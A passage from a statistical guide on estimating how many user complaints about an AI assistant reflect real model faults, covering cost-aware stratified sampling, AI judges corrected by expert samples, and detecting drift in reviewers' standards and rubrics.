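As before, W_h is the stratum's share of the frame and S_h is the standard deviation of its verdicts. One more review in the stratum lowers the variance of the overall estimate by about W_h² × S_h² / n_h². Dividing by c_h gives the reduction per dollar. If a dollar reduced the variance more in one stratum than in another, the developer could improve the estimate by moving money between them. The best division is therefore the one where the reduction per dollar is equal everywhere, and solving for n_h gives the rule. To spend a budget of B dollars exactly, the quotas are

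n_h = B × (W_h × S_h / √c_h) / Σ (W_k × S_k × √c_k)

A stratum where reviews cost four times as much gets half as many as it otherwise would, relative to the others.

Suppose that in the invented month a label costs $160 for complaints about health, money or law, which need a specialist, and $40 for all others. The design with a fixed minimum for severe strata then costs $55,000. The table shows other ways to spend the same amount, with the strata in the same order as before.

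| Design | Reviews per stratum | Overall margin (points) | Margin for health, money or law (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, ignoring costs | 707, 453, 104, 28 | 2.5 | 18 |
| Neyman, adjusted for costs | 737, 472, 108, 14 | 2.5 | 26 |
| Fixed minimum for severe strata | 450, 300, 125, 125 | 3.0 | 9 |

Adjusting for costs narrows the overall margin by less than 0.03 points, because the expensive stratum contains only 2% of the complaints. The adjustment would matter more if expensive complaints were common. For example, if two strata had the same size and variability but one cost four times as much per review, adjusting would reduce the cost of reaching a given precision by 10%.

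The adjusted rule also leaves only 14 reviews for the most dangerous complaints, so that stratum still needs a fixed minimum. Twenty specialist reviews cost $3,200 and give a margin of error of 21 points. Eighty cost $12,800 and give 11 points, and 125 cost $20,000 and give 9 points.

### A second reading or a new case

Once a reviewer has read a complaint, the developer can pay somebody else to read it again or spend the money on a complaint nobody has read. Let r be the number of readings per complaint and n the number of complaints. The variance of the estimated share and the total cost are

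variance = (case variance + reviewer variance / r) / n

cost = n × (case cost + r × reading cost)

The *case variance* comes from real differences between complaints, some of which nearly every reviewer would call faulty and some of which almost none would. The *reviewer variance* comes from chance differences between verdicts on the same complaint. More readings reduce only the second, while more complaints reduce both. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

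r = √((case cost / reading cost) × (reviewer variance / case variance))

Suppose a case costs $10 to retrieve and $30 to read, the reviewer variance is 0.04 and the case variance is 0.20. These variances would fit reviewers who find a fault in 40% of complaints and disagree with each other on 8%. The formula gives √(0.333 × 0.2), or about 0.26 readings per case. Each case needs at least one reading, so the best choice is exactly one. With $40,000, the developer could have 1,000 complaints read once, for a standard error of 1.5 points, or 571 read twice, for a standard error of 2.0 points.

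More disagreement between reviewers doesn't necessarily make a second reading worthwhile. The physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis disagreed on 22.5% of cases. At that rate, with the same 40% share, the formula gives 0.54. Two readings are better than one only when the result exceeds about 1.4, which would require a case cost above $68. The case cost could be that high if the developer interviews each user or rebuilds the conditions in which the model failed.

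*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found the same pattern when it simulated spending a fixed budget on labels for emotions in conversations. At all 15 budget settings, spreading the labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. The paper cautions that its findings apply only to its own datasets and procedure. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a similar choice. The organisers couldn't afford to have people check every citation in the competing systems' answers, so judges checked only the first source cited for each sentence in order to cover more topics.

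Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that, for training a classifier, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly if the workers are accurate enough.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reaches a very different result for comparisons between models on safety and toxicity. On one safety dataset, the best number of raters per item was 40, and it rose to 100 when the simulation tracked how each rater behaved across items. People disagree widely about what is toxic, so reviewer variance may be large compared with case variance. A complaint review with a clear rubric should need far fewer readings, but one that asks whether replies were "cold" may need more than one.

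Even when a single reading per complaint is best, the developer should pay for second readings of a random subsample, because otherwise it can't estimate the reviewer variance. A hundred second readings cost $3,000 and, if the true rate of disagreement is 8%, are enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points.

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are random, not shared. Extra readings won't correct a misconception that all the reviewers have, so some of the budget has to go to the reference panel. Adding reviewers reduces the error from differences in leniency more cheaply than adding complaints does. In the earlier example with six reviewers, training six more would cost $4,800 and lower the standard error by about half a point. Spending the same money on 120 more complaints would lower it by less than 0.1 points.

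### Correcting an AI judge instead of trusting it

An AI judge could probably score a complaint against the rubric for a few cents. Publishing the judge's average score would be risky, because nobody would know how far it was from the experts' average. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates that difference from a random sample of complaints that experts have also scored, then uses it to correct the judge's average over all the complaints.

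Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, describe the basic method and extend it to strata. For a faulty share, the basic estimator is

estimate = λ × J_all + (E_sample − λ × J_sample)

J_all is the judge's average over all N complaints, J_sample is its average over the n sampled ones, and E_sample is the experts' average over the same sample. The weight λ controls how much the judge's averages affect the estimate, and at λ = 0 the estimate is the experts' average.

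Suppose the judge finds a fault in 30% of all 100,000 complaints and in 31% of the 1,000 in the sample, while the experts find a fault in 40% of the sample. With λ = 1, the estimate is 30 + (40 − 31), or 39%. The formula adds the nine-point difference between the experts and the judge on the sample to the judge's overall rate. The result is one point below the experts' 40% because the judge's scores suggest that the sample contained slightly too many faulty complaints by chance.

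The estimate isn't systematically too high or too low, even if the judge is poor. The judge's average score in a random sample is expected to match its average over all the complaints, so the two λ terms cancel out on average. A poor judge can still add noise, and with λ = 1 the result can be less precise than the experts' average alone. Choosing λ according to how well the scores track the experts' verdicts avoids this in large samples and gives a useless judge a weight close to zero.

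With the best λ, the variance is that of the experts' average multiplied by

(1 − ρ²) + ρ² × n/N

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' verdicts. With n = 1,000, N = 100,000 and ρ² = 0.3, the factor is 0.703. The result is as precise as one from about 1,420 expert labels (1,000 / 0.703), so using the judge's scores is equivalent to adding about 420 labels. With ρ² = 0.05, it is equivalent to adding only about 50.

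In the stratified version, the developer calculates an estimate of this kind for each stratum, with its own λ, and combines them using the stratum weights. Fisch and colleagues expect the largest benefit when the judge is much better at some kinds of question than others. For example, if a judge is good at spotting faulty code but poor at judging medical advice, the stratified version can rely on it heavily for code and barely at all for medical advice.

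### How many expert reviews remain

At these correlations, experts would still have to do most of the labeling even if a judge scored an unlimited number of complaints. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* shows that if a review needs n* expert labels without a judge, it still needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²) with one. At ρ² = 0.3, that is 70% of n*.

By the same paper's calculations, adding more AI scores has diminishing returns. For a target of 100 labels, doubling the number of judged items from 200 to 400 reduces the expert labels needed from 95 to 92 when ρ² = 0.1, and from 33 to 25 when ρ² = 0.8. Sampling at different rates in two strata could save up to another 12.9% of expert labels when the judge was very good in one stratum and very poor in the other (ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1). With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. All these calculations require an estimate of ρ² from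 a pilot, and a developer that overestimates it will collect too few expert labels.

The judge doesn't have to score every complaint. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best share of judged cases to send to the more expensive rater:

share = √((judge cost / expert cost) × D / (V − D))

V is the variance of the experts' verdicts, and D is the average squared difference between the judge's scores and those verdicts. If the developer first rescales the scores to predict the verdicts as well as possible, D / (V − D) equals (1 − ρ²) / ρ².

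Suppose the judge costs 5 cents a complaint, an expert verdict costs $40, and ρ² is 0.3. Under the formula, an expert reviews 5.4% of judged complaints, or about one in 18. With 1,000 expert verdicts, the judge would score about 18,500 complaints for $925 and add the equivalent of 395 expert labels. Scoring all 100,000 would cost $5,000 and add the equivalent of only about 25 more. A judge with a ρ² of 0.05 wouldn't be worth running on every complaint, because that would cost $5,000 and add the equivalent of 50 expert labels, worth about $2,000.

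The formula also implies that a judge isn't worth using once D is nearly as large as V, and the best choice is then to send everything to the experts. For example, when experts find a fault in 40% of complaints, V is 0.24. A judge that answers only "fault" or "no fault" and disagrees with the experts on about 24% of complaints is then useless in its raw form. Rescaling its answers, which has the same effect as choosing λ, may still make it useful.

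### Using the judge's scores once

A developer can also use the judge's scores before sampling, by grouping complaints with similar scores into strata. This can reduce the variance as much as correcting the estimate afterwards, but doing both adds very little.

The reason is easiest to see with a judge that answers yes or no. Sampling its "fault" and "no fault" groups in proportion to their sizes removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, about as much as the correction would have removed. The judge's answers are all the same within each group, so they provide no information for a further correction.

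Liu, Zou and colleagues measured this overlap with finer scores. They divided each set of answers into ten strata by automatic score and sampled in proportion to stratum size. On their sets of human preferences, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without these strata. Correction without score strata reduced the error on those sets by about 4% to 38%, depending on the set and the method. When they did use the strata, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% across all their main tests.

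Stratifying by the judge's scores is the simpler choice when the judge can score everything in time, because the estimate is then a weighted average of experts' verdicts and nobody has to choose λ. But the scores shouldn't replace topic and severity, since the developer still needs separate results for severe complaints. Splitting each of the four strata in the invented month into five by judge score would give 20 strata. With a proportional sample of 1,000, those for health, money or law would get about four reviews each. Splitting only the large strata would make more sense.

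Correction is useful when the experts have already read their sample, because the developer can add a judge's scores afterwards. The developer can also try a better judge the next year without asking the experts to reread anything.

### How well judges recognise a bad answer

The value of these methods depends on how well an AI judge can predict experts' verdicts on real complaints. UXBench provides some evidence from a related task. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 1,000 responses that users had liked and 1,000 that users had disliked, and had the models classify each as liked or disliked. Every model leaned towards "liked".

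The last two columns of the table are calculated from Hong and colleagues' recognition rates. They show what each judge would be worth in the invented month if it recognised model faults as well as it recognised dislikes.

| Judge | Disliked responses recognised | Liked responses recognised | Implied ρ² | Extra labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.5% | 89.1% | 0.28 | 380 |
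| GPT-5.2 | 65.1% | 85.0% | 0.26 | 350 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11.6% | 99.7% | 0.06 | 60 |
| Hong and colleagues' trained judge | 72.4% | 82.1% | 0.30 | 420 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate untrained judge, at 75.3%. Hong and colleagues trained a judge on about 17,000 likes and dislikes, but it was only slightly more useful by this measure. Its main advantage was a better balance between the two kinds of error, which matters much less once experts correct the average.

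These calculations may not carry over to complaints. A complaint review covers only dissatisfied users, so the judge has to recognise which of them encountered a model fault, and UXBench doesn't test this. Judges may do better on this task than on UXBench, where wordiness was the most common failing in the disliked responses, because Hong and colleagues suspect that models notice such problems less readily than factual errors. They may do worse because a conversation in which the user complained about something trivial can look much like one in which the model failed.

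Tests with planted errors can make a judge look much better than it is. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Another model revised the answers, and an AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. The judge's agreement with human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on 94 usable samples, but only 0.24 on 63 samples where real users' feedback had prompted the revisions.

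The gap probably has several causes. With a planted error, the judge knew exactly what the correction should be, while real users may only have written that the answer was wrong. People may also disagree about whether a revision is satisfactory. The task was to check a repair, not to decide whether a model was at fault. With only 63 samples, the value for kappa is also rough.

Still, the gap could badly mislead a developer planning a budget. When the judge's labels and the humans' labels have the same share of yeses, kappa equals the correlation. A kappa of 0.81 then gives a ρ² of 0.66, which would add the equivalent of about 1,850 labels to a set of 1,000. A kappa of 0.24 gives a ρ² of 0.06, which would add about 60. A pilot should therefore use a random sample of real complaints.

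Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model was worse at judging corrections to errors it had trouble fixing itself. It preferred the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases when it could fix the error without feedback, and in 72.2% when it needed feedback. If a developer uses the same model to write answers and judge complaints, the model may overlook the mistakes it is most likely to make.

### Cheap judges and ordinary reviewers

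When a panel later corrects the verdicts of ordinary human reviewers, those reviewers do the same job as an AI judge, so the variance factor applies to them too. In the double-sampling example, their ρ² was about 0.42, and 1,000 ordinary verdicts replaced 100 panel verdicts.

Suppose a panel verdict costs $150, plus $10 to retrieve the case. The table compares three ways to reach a standard error of 2.6 points, using a ρ² of 0.28 for the AI judge.

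| First reading | Panel verdicts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewers on 1,000 complaints | 200 | $70,000 |
| None | 300 | $48,000 |
| AI judge on all 100,000 complaints | 216 | About $40,000 |

At these prices, the ordinary reviewers cost more than the panel verdicts they save. They would save money only if a panel verdict cost more than $370. The AI judge is less accurate than the ordinary reviewers but cheap enough to save money. If its ρ² on real complaints were 0.06, however, the panel would need about 282 verdicts, and the total cost would be slightly higher than with the panel alone.

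This comparison covers only the overall faulty share. Ordinary reviewers also record what went wrong, note missing logs and help engineers reproduce faults, all of which may be worth paying for. But a developer that wants only the share might do better with fewer reviewers with more expertise.

### A weak judge costs precision, not validity

A judge that misses almost four in ten disliked responses is usually thought to make a published figure less precise than a better judge would, but not less valid. The experts' sample shows how far the judge's average is from theirs, and the correction removes that difference. If the judge's ratings barely predict the experts', λ is close to zero, and the developer has wasted a few thousand dollars but still has the experts' estimate.

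This reply is right under certain conditions, most of which depend on how the developer runs the review. As in double sampling, the developer has to pick the experts' sample at random from all the complaints in each stratum, not just those the judge flagged.

The judge, its prompt and its settings also have to be the same for every complaint. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos, with a few examples in its prompt. When more of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers, and the measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one dataset and 15.6 on another, although the answers were the same. If the developer keeps one prompt throughout, a bias like this affects the sample and the other complaints equally and cancels out. But if an engineer improves the prompt after the judge has scored the sample,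 and the new prompt raises the judge's average on the other complaints by 20 points, then with λ = 0.5 the estimated faulty share would rise by about 10 points even though the true share had not changed.

The developer must not tune the judge on the same verdicts it uses to correct the judge. A judge tuned on the experts' 1,000 verdicts will make fewer errors on that sample than elsewhere, so the sample will understate its errors. The developer can avoid this by splitting the sample in two, tuning a separate copy of the judge on each half, and correcting each copy with the half it wasn't tuned on.

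In a small stratum, a λ estimated from a handful of verdicts is mostly noise. When Liu, Zou and colleagues fitted a separate correction in each of ten score strata per group, the mean squared error on their preference sets was 2.7% to 8.6% higher than with no correction. Using one λ for several similar strata is safer, and for a very small stratum the experts' average is usually enough.

The correction applies only to averages. A corrected share of 39% doesn't make the judge's verdict on any one complaint more reliable, so the developer shouldn't use that verdict to refuse a refund or close a ticket.

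Finally, the correction carries over any mistakes the experts share, even where the judge was right. The panel could usefully spend some of its time on a random sample of the cases where the judge found a fault and the experts didn't, as long as the developer keeps those extra verdicts out of the estimate.

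## When the standard of review changes

Suppose a developer repeats the review every month and the faulty share falls from 40% to 34%. The monthly figures alone don't show whether the model improved, somebody rewrote the rubric, reviewers began applying the same rubric more leniently, or users began complaining about different things.

### New rules, drifting reviewers and rising expectations

Rule changes are the easiest of these to trace because developers date them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions of the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The 27 October 2025 revision made some replies easier to fault and others harder.

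The revision added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Suppose a lonely user writes that only the assistant understands them, and the assistant replies that they don't need anybody else. Before the revision, a reviewer would have had to stretch a more general rule to call this reply a fault, but afterwards it clearly breached the new section.

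The same revision clarified that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a coding agent might open a project's notes and follow an instruction there about how to run the tests. Before the revision, a strict reviewer might have recorded a fault because the agent obeyed a file instead of the user, but under the clarified rule the agent behaved correctly.

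OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec is partly a target that OpenAI trains its models toward and also evaluates them against. When OpenAI revises the spec, the model in use may still reflect the older text. The faulty share could jump that day and fall again as training catches up, which would look like a decline in quality followed by a recovery.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the document moved from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, but kept some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Reviewers can apply a ban in much the same way every year, but principles require more judgement, so drift in the reviewers' own standards probably matters more when they apply principles.

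Reviewer drift leaves no dated document, because reviewers start to apply the rubric differently while its wording stays the same. For example, in January reviewers might accept a reply that only briefly suggests seeing a doctor to a user who has barely eaten. By June, after reading many replies that handled this better, they might record a fault for the same reply.

Users' expectations can also rise. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teaser-style phrases, such as offers to reveal three more things. People used to plainer replies may now dislike teasers they would once have ignored.

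When users become quicker to complain, the share of complaints that involve a model fault can rise or fall even if the model stays the same, depending on which conversations they complain about more. Suppose 2 million of 10 million conversations contain a fault, and users complain about 2% of those and 0.75% of the others. That gives 40,000 complaints with a fault and 60,000 without, so the faulty share is 40%. If users become twice as likely to complain about conversations without a fault, the share falls to 25%. If they instead become twice as likely to complain about conversations with a fault, it rises to 57%.

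The developer can often tell these changes apart by having reviewers judge some old complaints again and by looking at the comparison sample of conversations without complaints.

| What changed | Old complaints judged again | Fault rate in conversations without complaints | Rubric log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rubric | Verdicts change | Changes | New entry |
| How reviewers apply it | Verdicts change | Changes | No entry |
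| What users complain about | Verdicts stay the same | Stays about the same | No entry |
| The model | Verdicts stay the same | Changes | No entry |

Several of these changes can happen in the same month, and a change in what people use the assistant for can look like a change in the model. Comparing results within each topic helps distinguish the two.

### Criteria that change as people read

Reviewers may not know what they consider a fault until they have read some cases. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They watched people use EvalGen, a tool for setting the criteria by which a language model's outputs are graded. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise the criteria.

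Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes, then regrading the earlier work. They also discuss whether the criteria would settle if people graded for another hour or two. In a monthly review, the criteria may never settle for long, because each new model can produce kinds of replies that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric.

Later work found the same tendency but raised doubts about whether it always improves the criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), even experts who had started with criteria from their own field were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. The paper raises the question of whether this was genuine drift or a reaction to those particular outputs. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some participants made their criteria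 more specific and others made them broader, so a developer can't assume that revision will make a rubric stricter.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) also points out that scoring rules have to work for every input, not just the ones that inspired them. Suppose a reviewer sees an out-of-date exchange rate and proposes that replies must date every figure they give. The rule is sensible for exchange rates, but it would also penalize a reply for stating, without a date, that a marathon is 42.195 kilometres long.

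Reviewers should collect proposed changes to the rubric during the month instead of applying them at once. Before adopting a change, the senior reviewers can try it on a random set of old complaints. If a change can't wait, perhaps because the rubric missed a dangerous kind of answer, the team should rejudge the complaints it has already read that month.

A more detailed rubric can also raise the faulty share without making the standard stricter. Like the list of error patterns from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, it may help reviewers notice errors that they would have called faults under the old rubric if they had seen them.

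### When clear faults become rare

People may also widen a category when clear examples of it become less common. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested this in seven experiments with Harvard students.

In the first, each student saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For the first 200 dots, the computer drew half from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, these students called some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Students whose share of blue dots stayed at 50% showed no such change.

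The other experiments varied the conditions or the subject.

| Experiment | Students analysed | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Original version | Category widened |
| 2 | 39 | Students knew that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | Some had instructions to be consistent, and some of those could also win $10 | Widened |
| 4 | 37 | For some, blue dots became rare suddenly | Widened |
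| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Faces, judged as threatening or not | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Research proposals, judged as acceptable or not | Widened |

In the third experiment, the chance of a bonus seems to have weakened the effect without removing it, while instructions alone did not. The seventh experiment is the closest to complaint review. Students acted as members of an ethics board, and the share of clearly unethical proposals among those they reviewed fell from a third to about 4%. They then became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching as a remedy for itching.

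If reviewers of complaints behave this way, the faulty share could stay flat even as the model improves. Suppose 25 of every 100 complaints contain a clear fault and another 30 are borderline. Reviewers record a fault in half of the borderline cases, so the faulty share is 40%. A year later, 15 of every 100 complaints contain a clear fault and 30 are still borderline, but reviewers now record a fault in 25 of the borderline cases. The share is still 40%, although under the earlier standard it would have fallen to 30%.

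This example may exaggerate the danger, because prevalence fell much more steeply in the experiments than from 40% to 30%, and the students had no rubric or logs. The risk is probably greatest in strata where faults are already rare. A developer can also cause the problem by changing the mix of conversations that reviewers see. If 40% of complaints and 20% of other conversations contain a fault, adding as many other conversations as there are complaints lowers the share of faulty conversations that reviewers see to 30%. It's safer to keep the mix constant from month to month.

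Sometimes a standard should change. Levari and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for a shopper to accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but not for a police officer to start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A developer may want to hold a better model to a higher standard, but it should make that change deliberately and record the date, so that the higher standard doesn't hide the model's improvement.

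### Why feedback can reverse the effect

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered follow-up, found that the effect depends on whether people learn if their answers were right. The study recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 51. Each person judged dots both with and without feedback after every answer, as the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People widened what they counted as blue when they got no feedback, as in the original study, but narrowed it when they did.

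Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves answering "not blue" more often and compensate by answering "blue" to doubtful dots. With feedback, people notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more cautious. People changed how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue, but their ability to distinguish the colours hardly changed.

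An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that the category didn't widen among people who had done the feedback task first. They seemed to keep the caution they had learned.

So a developer that starts showing reviewers the reference panel's decision on every case could replace one kind of drift with the other. As faults became rarer, reviewers would start to miss borderline ones, and the estimated faulty share would fall faster than the true share. Feedback is still useful for training, but the developer should record when it began and avoid changing how often reviewers get it. Either kind of drift also changes sensitivity and specificity, so values measured a year ago may no longer correct the estimate accurately.

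The effect doesn't always appear. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reviews later studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. It also describes work in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the remaining examples of the rare category became more extreme. Mixing some old complaints about clear faults with the new ones might therefore help reviewers hold their standard, though studies of how people judge dots and bodies are weak evidence about how they review complaints.

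### A coder's threshold after a pause

A reviewer's standard can also shift within one small review task. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied how people talked to an AI assistant while solving Connect Four and Othello puzzles. Three language models labelled each message by majority vote according to what the person was doing, such as thinking aloud or asking for a solution. One of the researchers, who saw only the text, then labelled 150 messages to check the models.

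After a pause partway through, the researcher's threshold for "thinking aloud" shifted. Kappa with the models' labels was 0.40 on the first 65 messages and 0.67 on the remaining 85. The researcher then relabelled the first 65 in a new order, without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa between the researcher's two sets of labels was only 0.40 for "thinking aloud", compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for the other categories.

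Overall agreement with the models rose only from 0.61 with the original labels to 0.62 with the new ones, so anyone looking at the overall figure alone would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The move toward the models' labels doesn't prove that the later threshold was right. A reviewer who often disagrees with their own earlier labels may have become stricter or more lenient, or may be applying a vague category inconsistently. The direction of the changes helps to separate these explanations. If most of the changed labels went the same way, the threshold probably moved, but if they went both ways equally often, the category needs a better definition.

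### Anchor cases

An *anchor case* is a previously judged complaint that the developer gives reviewers again, without telling them, to check whether their standard has changed. A computer should pick the anchors at random from old samples within each stratum. It should also remove dates and model names, since a reviewer who knows that a case is old may try to remember the earlier verdict.

Suppose reviewers see 120 anchors. They change 18 verdicts from no fault to fault and 6 from fault to no fault. The net shift is 12 cases, or 10 percentage points. The standard error is

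√(changed verdicts − net shift² / anchors) / anchors = √(24 − 12² / 120) / 120 ≈ 0.040

so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. The reviewers have probably become stricter, but the size of the shift is very uncertain. With 12 changes in each direction, they would have been just as inconsistent but no stricter on average.

Detecting small shifts takes many anchors. At this rate of changed verdicts, a margin of three points would require more than 800. Adding 50 anchors a month uses about 5% of a budget of 1,000 reviews and gives a margin of about 12 points for one month, or 3.5 for a whole year. Monthly anchors can reveal a large shift early, but the developer has to pool several months to detect slow drift.

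Clear cases alone would not show whether reviewers' standards had changed. In the experiments with dots, people kept calling very blue dots blue and changed their answers mostly in the middle of the range. A developer can include extra borderline cases, as long as it weights them by their share of all complaints. If reviewers become 20 points stricter on borderline complaints, which make up 30% of the total, and judge the rest as before, the overall shift is six points.

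Anchors also become less useful over time. Reviewers will recognise a strange or upsetting case, and a case the team has discussed in training no longer tests anyone's independent judgement. Replacing some anchors each month reduces this problem.

### Old and new complaints in one batch

With a mixed batch, a developer can compare complaints from two periods without using anchors to measure how far the standard has moved. The developer takes random complaints from both periods, perhaps last October and this October, shuffles them together and has the same reviewers judge them all. If the reviewers have become stricter, they are stricter with both sets.

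With 400 complaints from each period and shares around 40%, the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points, so the comparison is better suited to a yearly check than a monthly one. Reviewers need the facts as they stood when the assistant replied, or they will blame it for not knowing about later events. Disguising the age of a reply can be hard, because replies from older models often have recognisable patterns.

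How much a newer model appears to improve on an older one can also depend on the standard reviewers now hold. The older model may have produced many replies that were acceptable then but fail today. Today's reviewers would find a large improvement, while reviewers from the earlier period might have found a small one, and both could be right by their own standard.

### Rotation and a dated log

If the whole review team changes in the month a new model is released, the developer can't tell whether the reviewers or the model caused a change in the results. Replacing a few reviewers at a time keeps enough of the same people to compare one month with another. Rotating reviewers between strata they are qualified to judge also prevents one person's leniency from permanently skewing the results for one topic.

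New reviewers provide another check. They haven't spent a year watching clear faults become rarer, so if experienced reviewers find many more faults than they do in a random half of the same complaints, the experienced reviewers may have begun to count more things as faults. The newcomers may also be missing faults, which the panel can check. Anyone returning from a long break should judge some anchors before starting on new complaints, given what happened to the researcher in the Othello study.

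The developer also needs a dated log of changes to the rubric. Each entry should give the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change and the strata the change is likely to affect. The log should also cover changes that affect verdicts without altering the rubric, such as a new review form, better server logs or a different amount of feedback.

Reviews often lag behind conversations, so the log has to include which version of the standard applies. For example, the Model Spec changed between 25 October 2025 and November, so a complaint made on that date and reviewed in November could be judged under either version. It is fairer to the model to judge its reply by the version in force when it wrote the reply. For comparisons over time, reviewers can give a second verdict under the version the developer has chosen as the common standard.

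### A frozen AI judge as a second witness

An AI judge can apply the same rubric to every month's sample with the same model, prompt and settings. If it reads each complaint separately, earlier complaints can't influence its later verdicts the way they might influence a person's. If the human reviewers' share rises while the judge's stays the same, that is a reason to check the anchors. The models' labels served as this kind of check for Li and colleagues, because the change in kappa coincided with the pause.

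But agreement among AI judges varied widely between categories in that study. Kappa among the three models was 0.81 for "thinking aloud" in Connect Four, but only 0.43 for whether the assistant had described the board. If a judge is unreliable on a kind of fault, its ratings are poor evidence of changes in that fault.

A frozen judge's accuracy can also change. A judge whose knowledge ends in 2025 may mark true statements about 2026 as errors, and there will be more of these every month. A better assistant may make subtler mistakes that the judge can't detect, so the error rate it reports would fall faster than the real one. In either case, the judge could become less reliable while the human reviewers stayed consistent.

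Regularly retraining the judge on recent verdicts could itself cause drift. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to sort items into two categories, one of which became rare. On a test where that category was still rare, the network recognised only 61% of the rare items but nearly all of the common ones. People did the opposite in the dot experiments. The network was far simpler than a modern language model, so the result shows only that such a bias is possible.

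The chosen version may also become unavailable. In February and March 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the GPT-5.1 models and several others from ChatGPT, although it announced no change to API access in February. A developer that relies on another company's model should run the old and new judges on the same complaints before losing access to the old one. A developer that runs an open model on its own servers avoids this problem.

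### A bridge between two rubrics

When the rubric changes, the developer can have reviewers judge a random sample of old complaints, say 400, under both versions.

| | Fault under new rubric | No fault under new rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault under old rubric | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| No fault under old rubric | 6 | 234 | 240 |
| Total | 136 | 264 | 400 |

The old rubric gives 160 faulty complaints and the new one gives 136, a ratio of 0.85. If last month's share was 40%, the new rubric alone would reduce it to 34%. The fall described at the start of this section would then not be evidence that the model had improved.

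The ratio has its own sampling error. Because reviewers judged the same complaints twice, the error depends on how many verdicts changed. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is about

√(changed verdicts / (old faults × new faults)) = √(36 / (160 × 136)) ≈ 0.041

The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.78 to 0.92, so the new rubric alone could lower a figure of 40% to between about 31% and 37%. Judging one set of 400 under the old rubric and a different set of 400 under the new one would give a much wider interval, from 0.71 to 1.02.

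Suppose the following month's share is 31% under the new rubric. Dividing by 0.85 gives 36.5% under the old rubric, which is 3.5 points below the original 40%. With 1,000 reviews in each month, the margin of error on that difference is about 5.4 points, so the model may not have improved.

A single ratio can also mislead if the mix of topics changes. Suppose half of the 400 old complaints were about coding and half were about advice.

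| | Old complaints | Faulty under old rubric | Faulty under new rubric | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Advice | 200 | 60 | 41 | 0.68 |
| Both | 400 | 160 | 136 | 0.85 |

If advice later makes up 80% of complaints and nothing else changes, the share under the old rubric would be 34%. Multiplying that by the overall ratio gives a predicted share of 28.9% under the new rubric, but reviewers would find 25.9%. The developer could mistake the three-point difference for an improvement in the model. It should therefore calculate a ratio for each stratum and convert each stratum's share before combining them.

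Opposite changes in different strata can also cancel out. After a revision like the one in October 2025, reviewers might find more faults in conversations about loneliness and fewer in coding agents' work, leaving the overall ratio near 1.

Small strata need more old cases than a proportional sample provides. Suppose a severe stratum has 60 old complaints, with 36 judged faulty under the old rubric, 31 under the new one, and seven changed verdicts. The interval for the ratio of new to old faulty verdicts runs from 0.74 to 1.01, so the developer can't be sure that the new rubric changes the rate of faulty verdicts in that stratum.

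A ratio also stops working if the faulty share changes a great deal. In the 400 cases, the new rubric kept 81.25% of the old faults and added a fault in 2.5% of the other complaints. If the old rubric's share fell to 10%, the new rubric would give

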